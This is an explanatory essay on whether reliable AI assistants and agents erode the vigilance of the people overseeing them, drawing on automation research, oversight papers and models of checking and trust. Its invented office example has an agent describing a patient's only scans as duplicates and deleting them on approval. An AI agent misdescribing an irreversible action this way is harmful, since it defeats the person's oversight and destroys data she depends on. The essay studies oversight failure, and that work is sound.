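# Does reliable AI assistance erode the vigilance users need to catch its rare failures?

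## What is the worry about reliable AI assistants?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, writes text or code, or carries out tasks for a person. People call it an AI agent when it takes a series of steps on its own, such as editing files or making payments. All such programs make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is the person using them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how widely developers and lawmakers rely on this safeguard: chatbot companies advise users to check important answers, agents stop to ask for approval, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The safeguard depends on the person paying attention. Since at least the early 1980s, researchers who study automation have suspected that people pay less attention to a machine the better it works, and several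 groups now suspect the same of AI.

In an invented example, the office manager of a small medical practice uses an agent to keep its files in order, and the agent asks her before each change. Over four months it makes about six hundred requests, such as to rename a letter or move a test result into the right patient's folder, and all of them are sensible. In the early weeks she opens the folders to check, but later she reads only the one-line summary before approving. Then, on a busy morning, the agent asks to delete a folder of what it calls duplicate scans, and she approves the request without opening the folder. The scans were the only copies, and the practice has no backup.

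If the agent had misfiled a letter every week, she might have kept opening folders, and then she might have opened this one. The worry, in its simplest form, is that the agent's good record helped to cause the loss.

### The claim in four links

Put more exactly, the claim is a chain, and it can break at any of four places.

1. Reliability removes small errors. As an assistant's *error rate* falls (the share of its outputs or actions that are wrong before any human check), the user also gets less *error feedback*, which is what she learns about that rate from errors that come to light. This need not happen. An assistant could go on making harmless slips while its serious errors become rare.
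2. Fewer visible errors lower the user's *vigilance*, the attention and checking effort with which she looks for failures. The link breaks if she keeps checking because she knows what a deletion can cost, or if she never checked much in the first place.
3. Lower vigilance raises the *miss rate*, the share of the assistant's errors that she fails to catch. It will not do so where she could not have recognised the error however hard she looked.
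4. The rise in the miss rate is large enough to increase total harm. Here the fall in errors pulls the other way. If an assistant makes a tenth as many serious errors, and its user goes from missing a fifth of them to missing all of them, half as much harm gets through as before.

Evidence for one link in the argument does not establish the next. If people in an experiment check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one, that supports the claim that seeing errors makes people more vigilant. It leaves open whether more checking would have caught any errors, and whether the unreliable machine did more damage despite the extra checking.

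Another possible explanation of the office manager's mistake is that she was never going to examine six hundred folders, and would have clicked just as quickly in the first week if the phone had been ringing. In that case, the agent's reliability did not erode her vigilance, because she had little to begin with, and a clumsier agent would have lost more files. Both explanations are consistent with her click, but they differ on whether a less reliable agent would have led her to check more carefully.

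### Trust, complacency and bias

Much of the literature discusses trust, which is different from checking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a psychological state and overreliance as a behaviour: accepting a wrong output, or handing over a task one should have kept. Overreliance does not always rise and fall with trust, because people also rely on a machine to save time or effort. The office manager might have doubted the agent but clicked anyway because the waiting room was full.

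*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how often the system is right on the particular task at hand. Six hundred good requests to rename and move files gave the manager sound reasons to trust the agent with those tasks, but she had much less evidence about deletions, which she had hardly seen it propose. Users can also trust a system too little, and Ibrahim and colleagues count ignoring good advice after seeing a machine err as a failure of this kind.

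*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. If the agent errs once in a thousand requests and the manager can undo any change, she may reasonably glance at only every tenth request. But her click was complacent, because the deletion was permanent and she could have looked inside the folder in ten seconds.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence. Suppose the screen had shown the folder's name, "originals", next to the agent's description of its contents as duplicates, and the manager had read both and trusted the agent. She would have discounted evidence she had seen, whereas a complacent user never looks for it. She could also be misled by a machine's silence, if she took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

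*Risk compensation*, a term from the dispute over seat belts and helmets, means taking more risk because one feels better protected. The manager would be compensating if she installed a backup service and, feeling safer, put the agent in charge of the billing records as well. She might check its work as much as before, but an error could now affect the billing records too.

### Where the idea comes from

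Discussions of this worry usually start with *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Bainbridge described how engineers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much of the job as they can, leaving operators only the parts that the engineers could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people do this badly, and worse as the system improves.

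Bainbridge's argument covers three ways of missing a failure, which later discussion often treats as one. The first is not looking. She held that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. In the office, the manager who leaves the folder shut misses failures this way.

A person can also look at something without taking it in. Plant managers tried to make operators pay attention by requiring them to log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The office manager might have opened the folder, glanced over the scans and seen the duplicates she expected.

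Finally, a person can look carefully and no longer be able to judge. Bainbridge argued that manual skills decay without use and that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they retrieve it often, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. She added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors could not be expected to have those skills. A manager who has not filed a scan herself for two years may not know how to tell an original from a copy, in which case telling her to pay more attention would not help.

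Bainbridge's paper supports both the view that good performance erodes vigilance and the view that vigilance is low to begin with. The remark about long acceptable operation is a claim about erosion. But Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies by Mackworth, published in 1950, from which she concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. That limit does not depend on a history of good performance, so it would apply even on an operator's first day.

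Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until correction is no longer possible, so the operator sees steady readings and then an emergency. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, without the gradual decline that engineers admired in human performance. She also argued against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

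Bainbridge concluded with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Her argument is about what operators need. She ran no experiment in the paper and did not say that automated plants had more accidents than manual ones, so the last step in the worry, that missed failures lead to greater total harm, is not hers.

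Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and proposed a single attention-based model for both. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This suggests a busy user more than a lazy or credulous one. It also suggests that vigilance depends on more than the machine's reliability, since the same person with the same machine may check well when she has nothing else to do.

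### Who makes the argument about AI

Mitchell and colleagues give the most developed recent version of this worry in their August 2026 position paper. They argue that overseeing an AI agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The user of an agent, they point out, wants the task done but is also supposed to guard against the agent's mistakes while it works. The agent produces plans, intermediate results and records of its actions faster than she can read them. It also interrupts her repeatedly for permission, which leads to what the field calls approval fatigue, where she stops paying close attention to what she approves. Since the agent seldom needs her to step in, she also loses practice at doing so.

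Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If developers count a tired user's quick approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. Mitchell and colleagues infer this possibility from how developers train the systems and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

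Only one part of their case depends on the agent being reliable, the claim that people lose the ability to engage with a system that rarely needs them. Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, and an agent that often made mistakes could cause it just as easily. Such an agent could also produce just as much text.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for her to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than habits can settle. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reply that reading an explanation takes the same scarce attention and that the explanation may be wrong. The third is that better-behaved models will make oversight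 unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown such models to be possible and that failures are part of acting in a human world. This is a fair reply to people who expect errors to vanish, but it does not answer those who accept that serious errors will continue and think they may become so rare that even an inattentive user is better off.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), an October paper on delegating work to agents, briefly cites Bainbridge's point alongside Green's 2022 argument that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms lead to rubber-stamping in practice. The most official and most cautious account is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Bengio and colleagues say that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that the evidence for it has grown. But they report that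 its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, and that few studies follow users over time. Some researchers fear that declining judgement could weaken human oversight of AI in critical sectors, but Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative for now.

### How reliable assistants are today

The worry assumes an assistant that is almost always right. On simple questions, the best models are now close to that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 prompts that people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all at Google, kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in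 four tries and people would find the failure absurd. They then arranged the prompts in families of four close variants and tested 18 models.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, the five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to do these tasks but occasionally failed.

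An accuracy of 97% means about one error in 33 answers. If errors were independent, a user who asked a hundred such questions would have roughly a 5% chance of seeing none. An agent would need a much lower error rate, about one in 900, to have an even chance of matching the office manager's record of six hundred correct requests in a row. Accuracy on ordinary requests may be closer to that level than the test result is, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that a model had gotten wrong. Accuracy on long tasks may be lower than the test result, since the test covers only single answers and excludes agents that use tools.

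Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who works only with text may see few of these errors. Kelly and colleagues also chose failures that look ridiculous and are easy to spot. Their figures do not measure how often an assistant makes a mistake that looks like good work, as the agent did when it described the only copies of the scans as duplicates.

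## When would fewer errors lead to more harm?

Whether missed errors add up to greater total harm is partly a matter of arithmetic. The harm to expect from an assistant's errors is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = tasks × error rate × miss rate × loss per missed error

When the error rate falls by a factor of *k*, total harm rises only if the product of the other three quantities rises by more than a factor of *k*. If a user keeps to the same tasks with the same stakes, the miss rate alone must rise by more than a factor of *k* for total harm to rise.

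Suppose an old assistant makes errors on 5% of 1,000 tasks and a new one makes errors on 1%.

| | Error rate | Miss rate | Missed errors | Loss per missed error | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 5% | 10% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| New assistant, same checking | 1% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New assistant, less checking | 1% | 40% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| New assistant, much less checking | 1% | 60% | 6 | 1 | 6 |
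| New assistant, less checking, double stakes | 1% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The new assistant makes a fifth as many errors, so it does more harm only if the user's miss rate rises more than fivefold, from 10% to above 50%. At 40% she is four times as likely as before to miss any given error, but she misses 4 errors in total instead of 5. The *offset* is the share of a safety gain that people lose by changing their behaviour. If she had kept checking as carefully as before, missed errors would have fallen by four, from 5 to 1. At a 40% miss rate they fall by only one, so she loses three quarters of the gain, an offset of 75%. At 60% the offset is 125%, and any offset above 100% means that harm increased overall.

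Higher stakes make the condition easier to meet. If the user trusts the new assistant with work where each missed error does twice as much harm, the break-even miss rate drops from 50% to 25%. Whether people give a machine higher-stakes work as they come to trust it is an empirical question.

Growth in the number of tasks can also outweigh a fall in the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps developers submit three times as many applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, even though no reviewer has become less careful. Each application is half as likely to end in a harmful approval, so whether the public is worse off depends on what the extra applications are worth.

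Lost vigilance can do only limited damage, because a user can't miss more than 100% of errors. A user who misses one error in ten can become at most ten times as likely to miss one, while a user who already misses four in ten can become at most two and a half times as likely. If an assistant makes a third as many errors on the same tasks with the same stakes, the second user will be better off even if she stops checking altogether. Fewer errors could therefore lead to more harm mainly for people who check well now.

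### When the severe errors remain

The formula uses an average loss, but deleting a set of scans can do far more harm than misfiling a letter. The worry is much more justified if greater reliability removes minor errors and leaves the severe ones.

Suppose an old assistant makes 490 minor errors and 10 severe ones over 10,000 tasks, while a new one makes 90 minor errors and the same 10 severe ones. Because the user sees fewer mistakes, she checks less, and the share of errors she misses rises from 40% to 80% for both kinds. Total errors fall from 500 to 100 and missed errors fall from 200 to 80, but missed severe errors double from 4 to 8.

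The user misses 124 fewer minor errors but 4 more severe ones, so total harm rises if a severe error does more than 31 times as much harm as a minor one. If a misfiled letter takes ten minutes to find, a severe error would have to waste more than about five hours, which the loss of a patient's only scans easily could.

Fewer errors would lead to more harm only if two things were true. First, the severe errors must persist while the minor ones disappear. If the new assistant also made half as many severe errors, 4 would get through, as before. Second, the user's attention to severe errors must depend on the minor ones she sees. An office manager who skims requests to rename files but opens every folder before a deletion would be just as likely to catch a wrong deletion after the minor errors disappeared.

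Harmful failures can also cluster in time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models organisations in which people and an automatic checker both look for errors. A stronger checker makes human skill less valuable while it is working, so an organisation invests less in that skill and its staff get less practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, the stronger checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, however, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for one that had the weaker checker. Even if detection stayed that low throughout each outage, the stronger checker would let more errors through overall only if it was unavailable for about a fifth of the work. It could do more harm at a lower outage rate if the most serious errors tended to occur during outages.

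### When checking is worth the time

Checking costs time, so a user who checks a better assistant less may be responding sensibly. A check is worth making when

error rate × chance that the check succeeds × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the office agent makes a mistake once in a thousand requests, and that opening a folder takes ten seconds and reveals nine mistakes in ten. If a wrong deletion wastes ten hours, opening the folder first saves 32 seconds on average, more than the ten seconds it takes. If a wrong file name wastes five minutes, checking saves only about a quarter of a second. On these figures, the manager was right to stop opening folders before renaming files, but should have opened one before the deletion.

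*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a user who chooses how long to check a draft. In its main example, a draft contains at most one error that matters, which the user takes five minutes on average to find. Repairing the error takes ten minutes if she finds it and ten hours if she does not. Each further minute of checking helps less than the one before, because she is more likely to have already found any error. On these assumptions, checking saves time on average only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain such an error.

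A user who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time would let through about 8.5 errors per 1,000 drafts, whether the assistant errs in 5% of drafts or in 1%. At 5% she checks for about nine minutes and misses 17% of the errors, while at 1% she checks for less than a minute and misses 85%. The fivefold rise in her miss rate cancels the fall in errors, so the better assistant only saves her time, eight minutes per draft. Once the error rate drops below 0.85% she stops checking, and any further improvement reduces the number of errors that get through.

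A steep rise in the miss rate therefore doesn't prove complacency. The exact cancellation depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors. In a variant where the user stops at the first error she finds, errors get through in slightly more drafts as the assistant improves, rising from 0.60% of drafts when it errs in 30% of them to 0.84% when it errs in 2%. This user is also behaving sensibly, since the time she saves matters more to her than the extra errors.

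Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, had made a more general argument in 2000. They held that researchers can call an operator complacent only after comparing how often she looked at each instrument with how often she should have looked, a standard known as optimal sampling. Nobody can watch several instruments at once, so even optimal sampling will miss some failures. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they objected that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

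Later definitions mostly accept this standard. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a scale for measuring people's tendency toward complacency, they generally require that a person monitors less often than a normative rate and that a failure results. But researchers have often measured only whether or how quickly people detected a failure, and a missed failure alone does not show that the person checked too rarely.

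*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the most efficient way to monitor a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation fell further short of efficient monitoring. But these people became more efficient over time, and the researchers concluded that complacency did not explain their poor performance. In Lijo's model, by contrast, a lower error rate justifies less checking. Whether reduced monitoring counts as complacent thus depends heavily on the penalties a researcher assigns to looking and to missing a failure.

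### When trust runs ahead of reliability

Lijo's user does worse if she thinks the assistant is better than it is. If she believes the error rate is half its true value but still checks, she lets through twice as many errors. If she believes the rate is below 0.85%, she does not check at all.

The most dangerous combination in this model is a small improvement and a large gain in trust. Suppose the error rate falls only from 5% to 4%, but the new version's reputation is so good that the user stops checking. Missed errors rise from 8.5 to 40 per 1,000 drafts. If the error rate had fallen to 1% and the user had stopped checking, missed errors would have risen only to 10. Less checking can easily outweigh a small improvement, which may help explain why recruiters in an experiment described by Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute, did better with an AI that was about 75% accurate than with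 one that was about 85% accurate.

Underestimating the assistant's reliability does less harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a user who believes the assistant is ten times better than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, after accounting for the extra errors. If she believes it is ten times worse, she loses about seven minutes to unnecessary checking. These figures assume an error rate high enough that she checks in either case. Lijo also tested misplaced trust with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that the drafts came from a source ten times more reliable than the real one, the model let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may respond differently to such information.

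A user also needs a lot of evidence before she can safely stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold, she must find no errors in a number of drafts equal to about three divided by that threshold. For a threshold of 0.85%, she needs about 352 error-free drafts of the same kind. The office manager's six hundred good requests would have justified skipping checks on renamings if she had checked them all.

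Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, also find that misplaced trust can reverse the benefit of a better AI. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among projects. She sets up each one, the AI attempts it, and she reviews and corrects the result for as long as she chooses. Spending less time on each review lets her take on more projects. A better AI increases the number of projects that succeed if she judges its ability accurately, but it can reduce that number if she overrates it, because she cuts back her own effort too far.

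Putting illustrative numbers into their equations gives a sense of the effect's size. Suppose the worker has 100 units of time and needs one unit to set up each project. Without AI, she does best by completing about 47 projects, of which 32 succeed. With an AI that gets half its attempts right, she does best by reviewing nothing, and 50 of her 100 projects succeed. But if the AI is right only 29% of the time and she believes it is right half the time, she again reviews nothing, and only 29 succeed. If she knew the true figure, she would review each project, and about 38 would succeed.

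In this example, the worker on her own had 15 failed projects, while the worker with the AI had 50, even though she correctly believed that it was right half the time. In Qi and Wang's model, a failed project earns the worker nothing but carries no further penalty. If each failure injured a patient or lost a client's money, she could do more harm with the AI than without it, even while making the best use of her time.

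### When someone else bears the loss

A user who applies the checking rule only to her own losses will check too little if other people bear most of the loss. In Lijo's example, suppose the user bears only a tenth of the damage from a missed error, so she loses one hour instead of ten. Checking is then worth her time only when more than 10% of drafts contain an error. With an assistant that errs in 5% of drafts, she checks nothing and lets through 50 errors per 1,000 drafts, while someone who bore the full loss would let through 8.5.

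This user already misses every error, so a more reliable assistant can't make her less vigilant. If the error rate falls to 1%, the number of errors that reach other people falls from 50 to 10. Her indifference is harmful, but it means a more reliable assistant is certain to help, provided that tasks and stakes stay the same.

An employer can pay people to check, but this becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. If a check takes five minutes and always succeeds, and the employer rewards staff only for the errors they catch, each reward must be worth at least 500 minutes' pay when one draft in 100 contains an error, and at least 5,000 minutes' pay when one in 1,000 does. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that a rational firm may respond by limiting its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and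 accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that an organisation that wants effort from its staff may invest less in the AI's reliability. As Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains, their model implies that a better AI can sometimes leave a firm worse off because people put in less effort. These results concern what is best for the firm, which may not be best for the people its errors affect. A firm that stops paying for checks because errors have become rare could still cause less harm than before. But if its customers bear the losses, it might stop paying for checks while errors are still common.

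## Do small errors keep people's trust accurate?

To decide how much to check, a user needs to know roughly how often the assistant errs, and she learns this mostly from the errors she sees. If it errs in 5% of tasks, she will usually encounter enough errors to estimate the rate, since the chance of encountering none in 100 tasks is only about 0.6%. If it errs in 1% of tasks, about 37% of users would encounter no errors in their first 100 tasks, and from experience alone they couldn't tell this assistant from one that errs once in 10,000 tasks.

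A longer record without errors lowers the plausible error rate only slowly. By the rule of three, which gave 352 error-free drafts for a threshold of 0.85%, 300 tasks without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 1%. This assumes that the user would have noticed every error. If she would have noticed only one in ten, the error rate could be as high as about 10%.

### How people learn about rare events

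People who learn about rare events from experience tend to give them too little weight when making choices. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for money. One choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons.

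Short samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, about seven times per button. As a result, many saw the rare outcome less often than its odds would suggest, or never saw it. In the problem with the sure loss, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent results. Results from the second half of their presses predicted 75% of their choices, and results from the first half predicted 59%.

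Some researchers think people give rare events too little weight only because they have seen short samples. Barron and Ursino (2013) attribute this view to Fox and Hadar (2006) and argue against it in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. If Fox and Hadar are right, a user who knew the assistant's true error rate would check its answers enough. If people also underweight rare events when they know how likely they are, she might still check too little.

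Experiments with longer records favour the second view. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) describes a 2003 study by Barron and Erev in which people chose between the same two options 400 times and saw the result each time. They still picked the 10% chance of losing 32 60% of the time. In a new experiment, Barron and Yechiam gave 24 students 100 rounds of a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. After every round the students saw what both options would have paid, so they all saw the same 15 big losses.

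In the second half of the session, the students estimated the chance of a big loss at 27% on average, compared with the rate of about 16% they had seen. They still took the gamble 80% of the time. An office manager might also overestimate her agent's error rate and still approve its requests without reading them, so users' stated trust in an assistant may be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

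The big losses made the students more careful, but only briefly. Over the whole session, they gambled in 56% of the rounds immediately after a big loss, compared with 77% of the others. If small errors affect users in the same way, each one would prompt a short period of checking, and a reliable assistant would seldom prompt any. But this extrapolates from experiments in which the rare outcomes came up at least once in 40 tries, far more often than a good assistant's serious errors, and participants didn't have to do any work to find them.

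### Near misses

Sometimes an assistant makes a serious error and luck prevents the harm. If the office agent had deleted some scans that had no backup a month earlier, and a colleague had happened to have copies on her laptop, the manager could have taken this as a warning or as evidence that things tend to work out.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people lean towards the second reading. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss in which chance averted failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of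 the probability of failure. This resembles the gap between estimates and choices that Barron and Yechiam found.

Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The facts often fit more than one interpretation. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls* reports that in one month at four American airports, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times in about 483,000 encounters. None collided, which could be due to skill or luck.

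The same article describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people already knew caused accidents. This is discouraging for users of AI agents, which can fail in ways that few people have seen before. It also suggests that a manager who had heard of agents destroying files would learn more from a near miss than one who had not.

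### Why missed errors go uncounted

A near miss at least comes to someone's attention, but an error that nobody notices looks the same as a success. This could set up a loop:

1. The assistant makes an error and the user, who did not check, fails to notice it.
2. She counts the task as a success, so she thinks errors are rarer than they are.
3. Because she thinks errors are rare, she checks less.
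4. She then catches a smaller share of the next errors, and her estimate falls again.

An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. A user gives an assistant 1,000 tasks a month. She estimates its error rate as the share of tasks in which she noticed an error the month before. The more errors she expects, the more carefully she checks. She catches half the errors if she expects 1% of outputs to be wrong, a quarter if she expects 0.5%, and so on in proportion, up to 90%. At first she believes the error rate is 2%, but the true rate is 1%, or ten errors a month.

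| Month | Error rate she believes in | Share of errors she catches | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.45% | 22.5% | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 11% | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.11% | 6% | 0.6 | 9.4 |

From the second month on, her estimate halves each month, until she misses almost all ten errors. With an assistant that errs in 5% of tasks, she would notice 45 errors in the first month, keep catching 90%, and miss five a month. In this example, she ends up missing twice as many errors with the more reliable assistant.

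As long as the error rate is above 2%, she notices enough errors to keep checking as hard as she can. Below 2%, she catches too few each month to keep up her checking the next month. She misses about two errors per 1,000 tasks when the rate is just above 2%, but eventually misses nearly 20 when it is just below. Further improvement reduces the number of missed errors again, and once the error rate is below 0.5%, she is better off than with the 5% assistant even if she never checks.

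The loop depends on her treating unchecked work as correct. In the second month she catches 4.5 errors while checking well enough to catch 45%, so she could work out that there were ten. The loop also depends on missed errors staying hidden. If a fifth of them came to light later, say because a patient rang about a missing letter, her estimate of the error rate would settle at about 0.33% instead of falling to zero. Her own checks would go on catching about 17% of errors, though she would still miss about eight a month. Errors that an employer planted among real cases would have a similar effect.

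### Does trust build up slowly?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that real users of AI, unlike the user in the illustration, may not start out vigilant. In its four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The researchers made the adviser right every time, half the time or never over the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

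In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. The third, with 420 students, used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI had to talk people out of something they knew. The fourth recruited people online, and some participants had another person as their adviser, and they had been confident of their fifth answer but were right only about half the time. "Feedback" in the table means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

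| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Switched if adviser had been right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied more on an AI with a good record when they got feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be chance. Some participants in that experiment got a one-line hint from the AI instead of a conversation. Far fewer of them switched, but again the record mattered only with feedback. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an AI that had always been right and 6% followed one from an AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were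 19% and 16%.

Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation, before it had a track record, adopted its answer. Among those whose AI was right in all of the first four conversations, 90% adopted its answer in the fifth, but this difference could be due to chance. One exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the AI argued for a true answer did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. Reliance fell more steeply than it rose. In the first experiment, reliance on an AI that was right half the time dropped from 77% to 54% over four conversations with feedback.

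These results fit better with the second explanation of the office manager's mistake, that she would have clicked just as quickly in the first week. They count against the idea that people start out wary and slowly become less careful. On this account, people start with high trust and errors lower it, so a reliable assistant would leave its users as trusting as they were at the start.

The experiments cannot rule out slower changes. Each participant had five short conversations in one sitting, and Jones and colleagues note that hundreds of interactions over months could have different effects. The researchers also measured whether people accepted advice, not whether they checked it, and paid nothing for correct answers. The second experiment supports only part of the self-hiding loop. Errors that nobody pointed out did not reduce reliance, but reliance did not rise over the conversations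 either.

Jones and colleagues also found that people may notice an error without becoming warier. In the second experiment, participants said the AI that was always wrong had made more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they followed both equally. In the third, among people who got no feedback, false claims in the first four conversations persuaded 48% of those who disagreed, compared with 81% for true claims. But those whose AI had been wrong four times were no more resistant to it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people need outside confirmation before they draw conclusions about the adviser. People get that confirmation as soon as they look for a misfiled letter, but they may never get it after a wrong answer to a question about history.

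### Do small errors predict large ones?

Even a user who sees every small error and takes it seriously may learn little about the severe ones. Researchers call current AI's abilities "jagged" because a system can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard. In the Google test of simple questions, for example, most errors were visual, so someone who saw them would have learned little about how well the same models handle text.

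Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to this unevenness. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

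The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because they are more surprising. Average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' general expectations of what AI could do for them fell somewhat further after failures on simple diagrams, but this did not clearly affect what they would pay. Overall, bids depended on how many failures people saw and hardly at all on whether the diagrams were simple or complex.

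Judging a tool by its small errors is reasonable when all its failures have the same cause. An agent that misreads file names will probably misfile letters and delete the wrong folders, so a misfiled letter is a warning about deletions. But an agent could read names perfectly and still be unable to tell an original scan from a copy. Users then couldn't learn from its filing record how likely it is to delete an original, and making it worse at filing would not help.

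The overall error rate can also be misleading about a particular kind of request. Suppose that ten of the office manager's six hundred requests were deletions, all of them correct. She can be fairly confident that the error rate across all six hundred is below 0.5%, but from the ten deletions alone, she can be equally confident only that the error rate for deletions is below about 26%.

### Can visible errors cause too little trust?

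Visible errors could also do harm by driving people away from a machine that is better than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, with the true results, while others saw their own forecasts, both sets or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students would determine a cash bonus.

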